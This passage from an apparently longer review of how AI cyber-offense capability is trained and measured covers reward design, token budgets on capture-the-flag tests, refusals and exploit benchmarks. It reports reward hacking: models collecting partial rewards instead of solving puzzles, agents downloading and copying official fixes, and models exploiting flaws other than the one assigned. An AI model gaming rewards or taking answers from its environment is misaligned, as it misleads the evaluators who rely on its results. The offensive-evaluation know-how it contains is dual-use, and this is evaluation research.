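Some evidence of transfer also comes from defensive work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following. Accuracy at identifying attack techniques in threat reports rose from 39.4% to 49.1%. Scores on HotpotQA, a general question-answering test outside the training data, rose by 45 points, a jump so large that it may partly reflect better-formatted answers. None of this work involved attacking systems.

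System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and risks, reveal little about the effect of training on security tasks unless they compare versions trained with and without those tasks. For example, OpenAI's plot of GPT-5.6's performance at different effort levels can't isolate this effect, because every point comes from the same trained model. Even a full list of training data wouldn't be enough to determine the effect, and Xiaomi's report also leaves it undetermined.

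### When the reward is wrong

A model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the researchers wanted. Muzsai and colleagues gave 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. A run could earn 0.8 without finding the flag. On hard puzzles, where the model almost never found the flag, it learned to collect the smaller rewards and stopped trying to solve the puzzle. So the researchers restricted training to easy puzzles. They also added penalties for inventing a flag or a tool's output.

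Pentest-R1's reward had a similar weakness, because it could favor slower solutions. Each working command earned 0.1 and the flag earned 1.0, so an agent that found the flag on its eighth command could earn 1.7, while one that found it on its first earned 1.0. The drop in token use suggests that the model didn't learn to delay finding the flag.

Rewarding speed can also backfire. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the model began trying familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that they would work. By the end of training, its success rate on new machines was 75%, compared with 83% for a model rewarded only for success. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so that gap alone could be due to chance, but adding the bonus to another reward also lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. The researchers instead chose a small bonus for using less time,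 capped so that every success earned more than any failure.

Success is harder to define for flaws in real software, because complex programs can crash in dozens of ways and an agent may trigger the wrong crash. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version. *MiMo-V2.6* points out that this rejects correct answers when the repair was incomplete, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can also produce a wrong verdict. Xiaomi's check instead requires the type and location of the crash to match the original bug report. It could still accept a different bug of the same type in the same function, but it takes little compute and always gives the same verdict.

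Turning a flaw into a working attack raises the same problem. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for this task, uses an AI judge to check that the agent exploited the flaw it was given and not an easier one nearby. Xiaomi decided against AI judges for its security rewards because their verdicts on the same input varied from run to run.

Agents can also find the answer in the environment. In Xiaomi's software repair tasks, some downloaded a newer version of the program and copied the official fix. Xiaomi cut off network access and had another agent search for remaining loopholes until it could find none. During the final training run, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts.

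### Narrow training and contaminated tests

A model can do very well on the kinds of task it was trained on but poorly on a closely related one. Normann and colleagues left one kind of privilege escalation, escaping from a software container, out of training. Their final model succeeded in two of ten runs on it and in every run of the other 11 scenarios. It recognised each time that an escape was possible but usually couldn't complete it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten runs. The smaller model probably lacked the necessary knowledge, which practice on other tasks couldn't supply.

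Muzsai and colleagues' model also gained much less outside its training tasks. On 120 picoCTF challenges, the versions that received hints during training solved 18% in at least one of eight attempts, 11 percentage points more than before training. The version trained without hints gained only one point. But 95 of the challenges came with files that the agent couldn't process efficiently, so the scaffold may have lowered the scores.

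Models overfit to the training machines even when tested on the kinds of task they had practised. In all four of Normann and colleagues' reward experiments, success on new machines peaked between training steps 200 and 400 and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high.

Contamination is harder to rule out. Zhuo and colleagues removed test competitions from Cyber-Zero's training data and three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo's. Kong and colleagues trained on walkthroughs from Hack The Box, a practice platform that also ran one of the competitions Cybench takes its tasks from. They don't report checking for overlap. Any published solutions the base models had already seen would affect scores both before and after security training, but the training could make a model better at recalling them. Freshly generated tests avoid most of this problem.

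### Longer tasks

Rewards become rare as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 runs has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and the model learns nothing from groups without one. The small experiments avoided this problem by keeping tasks short. Muzsai and colleagues allowed four tool calls per puzzle, Kong and colleagues trained with eight turns, and Normann and colleagues trained with 20 rounds. Their results are weak evidence about intrusions that take dozens of connected steps.

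Giving models partial credit during training could help. *Mastermind* (2026) trains one model to write strategies for CyberGym tasks and rewards it for the milestones reached when a second, fixed model carries out the strategies. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), an imitation study, suggests giving credit only for the parts of an attack program that ran or that tests confirmed. But the milestones must measure progress accurately, and Normann and colleagues decided against rewarding intermediate steps because they had no reliable way to check progress across different kinds of privilege escalation.

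### Trained specialists and frontier models

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that small specialist models can match or beat much larger general ones. This depends on which general models they are compared with. The survey's example is a 7B specialist that beat Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. CTF-Dojo's best model averaged 31.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 39.0%, and general models have improved a great deal since that comparison.

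In a more recent comparison by Normann and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, while their specialist model scored 93.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the general model that had supplied the training transcripts, scored 99.2%. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.7, but this test can't measure how much further ahead they are because Opus 4.7 already has a perfect score.

The specialist's advantages were speed and cost. When limited to five rounds, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Opus. Each success cost about a fifth of a cent, 83 times less than with Opus, and the specialist ran on a single consumer graphics card. Training it cost about $121.

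Extra inference-time compute could largely make up for a lack of specialized training. DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds. Within 60 rounds it succeeded in 92.5%, almost matching the specialist's score at 20 rounds. An evaluator who stopped at 20 rounds would have concluded that the specialist was far more capable.

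## Setting a compute budget for capture-the-flag tests

DeepSeek V3.2's improvement between 20 and 60 rounds in Normann and colleagues' tests shows how much a limit can change a result. An agent that fails a CTF at the limit may lack the skill or may just need more time. A larger budget helps to distinguish these cases, but it costs more, and some models and tasks benefit from it far more than others.

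### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint test of whether recent models could use more compute than evaluations normally allowed. Each organisation ran a subset of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular at 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

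Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. In about 8% of AISI's tasks, models found the flag only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The samples were large enough to show that more budget helped, but too small to measure the success rate at any one budget precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more runs. AISI and Irregular also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. However, models using the same type of scaffold gained different amounts from more budget, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model.

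McFadyen and colleagues plotted fuller capability curves from AISI's data on 71 CTF tasks, with ten models and five runs per task. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it found the flag. The success rate at a budget of 5 million tokens, for example, is the share of runs that found the flag by that point. One set of long runs therefore gives the whole curve, as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. An agent that knows its budget might pace itself differently.

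The test for whether a curve had levelled off compared the success rate at 50 million tokens with the rate at 25 million. All ten models counted as still improving, but the threshold was only one percentage point of growth per tenfold increase in budget, or 0.3 points per doubling. With 355 runs per model, two flags found in the second half of the budget would be enough, so a curve that met the threshold may have very little left to gain.

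All ten models could solve the same 27 of the 71 tasks. On those tasks, according to the fitted trend, the newest model used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest. But the large budgets mattered for the harder tasks.

Long runs also cost less than you might expect from their token counts. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

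### The log-linear rule

On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. As a formula:

success rate = a + b × log2(budget)

Here b is the gain per doubling, and a is the predicted success rate at a budget of one unit, such as 1 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or log2(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the 25-point gain works out to 25 ÷ 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points per doubling. Under this rule, another 10 points would take about 1.86 doublings, which multiplies the budget by 2^1.86 ≈ 3.6, to roughly 180 million tokens. The next 10 points would take a budget of about 660 million tokens.

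The straight line can't hold at every budget. In this example, it predicts a success rate above 100% beyond about 410 billion tokens and below zero under about 1 million. It should flatten well before 100%. The straight stretch probably occurs because some tasks need far more work than others. If the tasks' token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes roughly the same number of additional tasks solvable. Eventually, most of the remaining tasks need something that more tokens can't supply, such as a technique the model doesn't know. The line also flattens if the test runs out of longer tasks, so a plateau may reflect the limits of the test rather than those of the model.

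This makes it risky to extrapolate from small budgets. Any two points fit a straight line, and a curve measured up to 10 million tokens doesn't show whether it bends at 30 million. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but for now evaluators still need at least a few long runs to check a forecast.

Many evaluators report the score at the plateau. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this score is not well defined if the curve never levels off. Evaluators can instead choose a target score and report the compute needed to reach it. If the threshold for concern were 20%, the model in AISI's illustration would reach it at about 14 million tokens. Neither figure means much to a reader who doesn't know the limits of the test, and published evaluations often leave them out. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported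 results on their seven benchmarks, and 69% of those sources gave no token limit.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

In July 2026, AISI published a follow-up that related the budget to the length of the task. For each of 78 CTF tasks, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any of 11 models and compared its tokens with the time a skilled human would need. They found a power law:

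tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

The constant c sets the scale, and the fitted exponent α was about 0.7 to 1.0, a range that also covers 211 software tasks from METR. If a task takes a human ten times as long, it needs five times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.7 and ten times as many with an exponent of 1.0. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are rough orders of magnitude at best, and they rise faster than the fitted exponents allow, since even with an exponent of 1.0 an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

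A typical successful run needs more compute than the successful run that used the least. Tasks that no agent solved within the cap have no successful run to measure, so the data probably leave out some long tasks with very high requirements, which would make the exponent look smaller than it is. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. The trend still explains why a fixed budget biases results against long tasks, because the budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while short tasks get a full attempt.

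Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. For the best models, AISI estimated a time horizon at 80% success of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at 50% success. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

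AISI estimates that giving the best models 20 times the budget increased their horizon sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle and the power law held exactly, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, so something else also limited the result, possibly the test itself. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted.

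According to the same post, AISI had kept its cap as low as 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the newest models solved so many tasks that a horizon became impossible to calculate. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A small budget can therefore be useful for comparing models over time, because it leaves room for differences between them, but it understates what each model can do. The July estimates come from a logistic curve fitted with a penalty, which can give a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, although that estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

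The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra compute. According to The Decoder's report on the July study, time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Both are shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered a longer period and left out the newest models.

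Older estimates need the same caution. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTFs. Those models were weaker than today's, and Peters used AI help to estimate how long most of the tasks take humans. But a limit of 25 tool calls would also stop a strong agent on many hard puzzles.

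### One long run or many short ones

A fixed token budget can cover one long run or several short ones. In AISI's illustration, a single run of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same budget would cover 25 runs of 2 million tokens, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds appears to be 1 − (1 − 0.05)^25 ≈ 72%, which makes the short runs look far better.

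But an evaluator should estimate p separately for each task, apply the formula to each one and then average the results. As GPT-4o's results on InterCode-CTF showed, putting an average success rate into the formula can give the wrong answer. If the model had a 50% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the others, its average would still be 5%, but 25 attempts would solve only about 10% of the tasks, and the single long run would do better. Attempts at the same task share a model, a prompt and any gaps in the model's knowledge, so failing the first makes failing the second more likely.

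Repeating short runs also can't solve a task that needs more tokens than each run allows, such as finding a flag that takes at least 10 million tokens with runs of 2 million tokens each.

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget for one long run with splitting it across several short runs on five benchmarks outside security. The closest to a CTF is the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. With 10 million tokens in total, one long run solved 65.7% of tasks on average, while ten short runs solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The short runs began to do better only at a total budget between 5 and 10 million tokens, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

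An evaluator who does several long runs per task doesn't have to choose between long and short attempts in advance, because the first 2 million tokens of a 50-million-token run can be scored as a 2-million-token run. Five long runs per task are enough to compare one long attempt with a few shorter ones, but they provide little evidence about 25 shorter ones.

Even a large number of independent attempts may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that revising the agent's prompt between attempts worked better on InterCode-CTF than repeated attempts using the same compute. The comparison applies to puzzles that reset after each attempt. When the target keeps its state, the researchers count only one attempt because they assume an attacker has just one chance to break in.

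### Cost per success

A model that rarely solves a challenge can still solve it at a price many criminals could afford. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving between machines, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

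Those two figures are very uncertain. The percentages fit one success in 59 runs and one in 24. At the 95% confidence level, one success in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 21%, so the real cost per success on the harder challenge could be between about $190 and $38,000. An evaluator who relies on cost per success should either do enough runs to see several successes or report the range.

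Cost per success is undefined when a model never succeeds, but the amount spent still matters. If ten runs at $10 each all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which would make the cost per success as low as $39. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

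Cost per success is most relevant when an attacker can keep trying, for example by targeting many systems when nobody reacts to failures. Against a well-defended target, one failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the route, so the chance of succeeding in the first few attempts matters more. Because prices change, Irregular suggests reporting tokens as well as dollars.

The metric can also help evaluators choose a stopping point. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at one task and calculates the results under five spending caps. For simplicity, assume that each successful run finds the flag just as it reaches the cap in that row.

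| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $2 | 10 | $199 | $20 | $11 |
| $4 | 25 | $379 | $15 | $12 |
| $8 | 33 | $679 | $21 | $38 |
| $16 | 36 | $1,215 | $34 | $179 |

The cost per success is lowest with a $4 cap. With a $1 cap, almost all the money is spent on runs that stop too early, while with a $16 cap, much of it is spent on runs that went wrong much earlier and will never recover. The cost per success starts to rise once each extra success costs more than the average so far. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult challenges, and they suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget.

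The low point is the natural place for an attacker to abandon a run and start again, but the model can still succeed beyond it, and an evaluator who stopped at $4 would miss 11 of the 36 successes. Missing them hardly matters when 25 other runs succeed, but on another task the only successes might come late. The low point also differs between tasks, so an average over a whole benchmark would be too high for easy puzzles and too low for hard ones. A sensible compromise is to find the low point for each level of difficulty, use that budget for most of the repeated runs, and give the unsolved tasks a few much longer runs. AISI is developing a related idea, a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks.

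Plotting success rate against token budget is a better way to choose a limit than counting the runs that hit it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model whose failed Cybench runs mostly ended when the tokens ran out. When the researchers simulated different limits, 5 million tokens gave almost no improvement over 2.5 million. The model was spending its tokens on an unproductive strategy. A CTF agent that doesn't know how to proceed will often keep trying until something stops it, so most failures may end at the limit whatever the limit is.

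### Spending caps on Cybench

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped spending instead of tokens. They ran each model three times on 39 Cybench tasks, or 117 runs per model, and stopped most models' runs at $2.10. The agents could use a command line and Python, had three chances to submit the flag, and weren't told about the spending limit. The researchers then rescored the completed runs with a cap of $0.80, counting any run that had spent more as a failure. Both scores come from the same runs, so luck in separate attempts can't explain the difference.

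| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at $2.10 | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 2.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |

GPT-5.5 had almost reached its plateau at $0.80, while the other two models were still improving. Opus was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 at $0.80 and 20 points behind at $2.10. A budget that is large enough for one model can therefore be too small for another, even on the same tasks.

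The same spending cap also allows different models to do very different amounts of work. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, made an average of 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and it was still solving tasks after more than 800 calls. A cap on calls would have greatly reduced its score. A spending cap suits questions about what an attacker could afford, and a token cap makes it easier to compare results after prices change.

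With the lower cap, the 117 runs by DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $30.43 and produced 89 successes, or $0.34 each. With the higher cap, they cost $48.88 and produced 101, or $0.48 each, so the 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 apiece. The paper's figures for cost per solved task are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of tasks solved in one. An attacker who could retry freely might prefer the lower cap, while an evaluator interested in the model's full ability would want the higher cap, or perhaps an even higher one.

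### Refusals

Some of the lowest scores in the study were due to refusals rather than ability or budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106 of the 117 runs, though it solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused every run before using any tools and scored zero.

Raising the budget does little for a model that refuses at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run, and its capability curve would have looked flat at 9%, like that of a weak model that had plateaued. Refusals also distort cost per solved task. A refused run costs almost nothing, so GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to be the cheapest model in the comparison by that measure.

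Leaving out the refused runs doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks a model accepts may be easier than those it refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 100% if only its accepted runs had been counted. When Kassianik and colleagues tested it again after OpenAI had verified their account, it scored 87.2%. The change from its actual score in the first test probably reflects fewer refusals, but the researchers caution that the date and OpenAI's systems may have differed too. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two tests.

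The score that counts refusals as failures is a fair measure of what an ordinary user would get from the model, but it can understate what the model could do for someone with more access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one tier that gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards tailored to their work and another that offers models trained specially for cybersecurity. The same model name can therefore refer to systems that refuse at very different rates. An evaluator should report the number of refusals beside the success rate. They should also record the account's access level and the date of the test, since the logs may not show the account's status or whether it changed.

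### Why feedback affects the value of compute

An agent can make good use of a long run if it can tell whether its ideas are working. In the toy decoding puzzle, one command was enough to rule out a wrong guess. Without that feedback, an agent may use millions of tokens building on its first mistake.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback, though not on security tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million improved performance by 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submitted answer was correct, and by 8.3 points when it wasn't. Part of the difference may come from repeated guessing, which would not work with a long, random flag. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems where the agents could run code to test their ideas, a larger budget helped almost equally with and without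 feedback, by 11.9 and 11.4 points. That comparison used only 12 problems, but it suggests that an agent needs some way to check its work and that the evaluator doesn't always have to provide it.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) examined how extra time affects an agent that can run its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 tried to break cryptographic schemes, first with two hours per task and then with 16. The longer runs solved 57 tasks that the shorter ones had failed. In about 49 of those, the agent had already found the weakness within two hours but still needed to find a practical method, finish a search or debug its program. A second two-hour attempt might also have solved some of them. Both runs failed another 386 tasks.

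Business-logic flaws provide much less feedback. A program with such a flaw works as written but lets a user do something its rules should forbid, such as reading another customer's order. These flaws produce no crash or readable message, and the agent has to work out what the rules should be. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reports eight successes, 131 failures and 21 blocked runs in an experiment with larger budgets. In one failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 over 238 turns, tried 10,000 identification numbers and tested several other kinds of attack. It reached the time limit without proposing any flaw because it never worked out which user should have access to what.

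Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending also did little for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Boss of the SOC, a public defensive exercise in which an agent searches security logs to answer questions about past attacks. The model scored 73.0% with a $2.10 cap per question and 73.9% with a $4.20 cap, a difference well within the range of chance. They conclude that success depended more on careful searching than on the size of the budget. The extra money often went to more searches after the agent had overlooked the key field in the logs. The agent received a hint after each wrong answer, but when a search returns plausible records, an agent has little reason to suspect that the important ones are elsewhere.

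The doubled cap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent rarely needed the larger budget. The runs with the higher cap cost less in total, $39.29 compared with $43.50, and in the original runs the agent earned no points on any question that cost more than $0.80. Other models did gain from spending more than $0.80. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive questions and 2.6 on Cybench, while Opus gained 2.6 on the defensive questions and 18.8 on Cybench. AISI also found roughly log-linear gains on its cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a budget suited to one kind of task will suit another, or that a model that levels off on CTFs will level off elsewhere.

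## Measuring exploitation of real software

Tests on real software involve three tasks: reproducing a known flaw, turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and finding a new flaw. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which task it measures and what the agent was given at the start.

### How the three tasks differ

To reproduce a known flaw, the agent has to write an input that makes the program fail in the expected way. Much of this work is tracing data through code. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a certain four-byte signature, and the faulty line runs only if a length field later in the file is wrong. Random bytes would match the signature about once in 4.3 billion tries, but an agent that reads the code can copy it. The agent must also make the length field wrong while passing every other check. Longer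 reasoning should help it keep these constraints consistent, and it can quickly check the input by running the program.

An exploit has to do more than crash a program. It has to make the program do something the attacker wants, usually run the attacker's own code. Reasoning helps with planning, because each step has to produce something the next step can use. But some of the facts the plan depends on, such as where the program has put its data in memory, exist only while the program is running. A sensible plan can fail because memory isn't arranged as the agent assumed, and the agent can only discover this by experiment. Execution feedback therefore matters more for exploitation than for reproduction.

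An agent looking for a new flaw has no description to work from. Reasoning can help it choose where to look and work out what might be wrong there. A crash confirms a suspected flaw, but the flaw may still exist if the program runs normally. Even a short description makes a large difference. In *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% with only the code.

### Reproducing known flaws

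The 2025 CyberGym study compared four models on the same 300 reproduction tasks with more and less thinking. GPT-5 solved 23 tasks (7.7%) at minimal effort and 66 (22.0%) at high effort, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, improved only modestly with thinking turned on.

GPT-5's gain was large partly because it solved so little at minimal effort. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off solved 17.9% of the full benchmark, more than twice GPT-5's minimal-effort rate. Claude may have made up for the missing thinking by planning in its visible text, as agents in Evolve-CTF could.

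Every run had the same limit of 100 steps, but the runs with thinking could use more output tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether agents would have done better if they had used the extra tokens for more steps instead of thinking. However, the models tended to succeed early, and runs that came near the limit mostly failed.

Scores have risen a lot since then. With one attempt at each task in *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51%, Opus 4.6 solved 67% and Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 83%. These results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements, and there is less room to measure it now that Mythos Preview leaves only 17% of the tasks unsolved.

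### Reasoning effort and working exploits

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) is a harder test of whether agents can both reproduce and exploit flaws. It gives them two compiled versions of a program, one from before a security fix and one from after, with no source code or description. The agent must work out what the fix changed, trigger the flaw in the old version and then exploit it to steal a flag. Across 100 tasks, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 triggered 88 flaws but exploited only 20.

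On 20 of the tasks, the researchers also ran Codex without reasoning, and without the fixed version of the program.

| Reasoning | Program versions supplied | Triggered | Exploited | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Both | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | $31.42 |
| None | Both | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | $2.33 |
| Maximum | Old version only | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | $36.59 |

Reasoning clearly helped Codex trigger flaws. The evidence that it helped with exploits is weaker because only five tasks changed outcome, all from failure to success. If reasoning made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

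The average gain may also be smaller than in the table. In a separate test of repeated attempts on 20 tasks, a single Codex run triggered 68.3% of the flaws and exploited 11.7% on average. Three runs combined triggered 90% and exploited 25%, the same as the maximum-reasoning row. If the tasks and settings were the same, that row shows either an unusually good run or the best of several, and the typical gains from reasoning would be about 38 percentage points for triggering and 12 for exploitation.

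Maximum reasoning also cost 13 times as much per task as no reasoning. Each triggered flaw cost about $35 with maximum reasoning and $8 without. The agent without reasoning never produced an exploit, but the researchers spent only about $47 on it. A fairer test would match the spending by giving that agent 13 attempts at each task.

In one task, the agent with maximum reasoning found the faulty function, confirmed that it could corrupt memory and built an exploit. The agent without reasoning sent many random inputs to a different part of the program and submitted one without checking it. Wijayadi and colleagues note that tool failures also contributed to the gap between the settings.

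The fixed version of the program also helped. Without it, Codex triggered seven fewer flaws and exploited three fewer, even though its runs cost more. The agent can compare the two versions to see where to look, and run both to check that an input crashes only the old one. An evaluator who withholds this kind of information could wrongly attribute the agent's failures to weak reasoning.

### From a crash to control

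Many agents can trigger flaws that they can't exploit. In the full CyberBinGym test, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 flaws, nearly as many as Codex, but exploited only six. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the researchers also looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. Codex got no further than a crash on two of them, and Claude Code got no further on 13. In successful runs, agents kept considering what the corrupted memory would let them do next, while in failed runs they often stopped at the crash or stuck with an idea that the program's behaviour had already contradicted.

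*ExploitGym* isolates this step by giving the agent the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw. In May 2026, with two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. The newer Opus 4.7 exploited only seven. It often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

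The count also depends on what qualifies as success. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total, but in 69 cases it used a different vulnerability from the one it was given. Those runs are failures when measuring whether a particular vulnerability is dangerous, but they still matter for judging whether the agent can break into the program.

Standard protections and the developers' safety filters were switched off in those runs. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 21 of its 120. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because an agent may fail to repeat a success even under identical conditions. When switched on, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of tasks, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the others.

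A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far an unsuccessful agent got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. Its 41 tasks involve known flaws in the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with its standard protections on. The agent receives a description of the flaw, along with the fix, and has 300 turns.

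Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, with three attempts at each. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test, but their partial results varied widely. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws and Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered five, although both would score zero on a pass-or-fail test. Several models gained some control inside the JavaScript component but couldn't get past the barrier around it. Their unsuccessful runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley doubt that a shortage of turns was the main problem. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average, or about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited.

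### Perfect scores and fresh flaws

Within four months, a publicly released model had the maximum score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company combined five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any of them achieved code execution. Otherwise, the score for that flaw was the fraction of the 16 capabilities that the attempts had demonstrated. The scores therefore aren't the percentage of flaws exploited. For example, a model could score 78.5% by achieving code execution on 57% of the flaws and getting half credit on the rest.

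Astra may also have memorised some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to achieve code execution. Because of such concerns, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure memorisation, since the new flaws may be harder to exploit and some may not allow code execution.

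Sol's 5.5% is too low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the score to this limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The higher score reduces Astra's advantage from a factor of seven to about 3.4. The limit roughly halved Sol's score, although it had seemed to matter little for the weaker public models in May.

### Finding new flaws

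Agents could already find some previously unknown flaws in 2025. *CyberGym* tested two models on 431 open-source projects without giving them descriptions of any flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort found 22. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to reasoning alone, but GPT-5 also did better on known flaws.

FrontierCyber, a private test run by Irregular, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each of its 226 challenges has a goal that evaluators can verify. Reaching the goal may require finding a new flaw or exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

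| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
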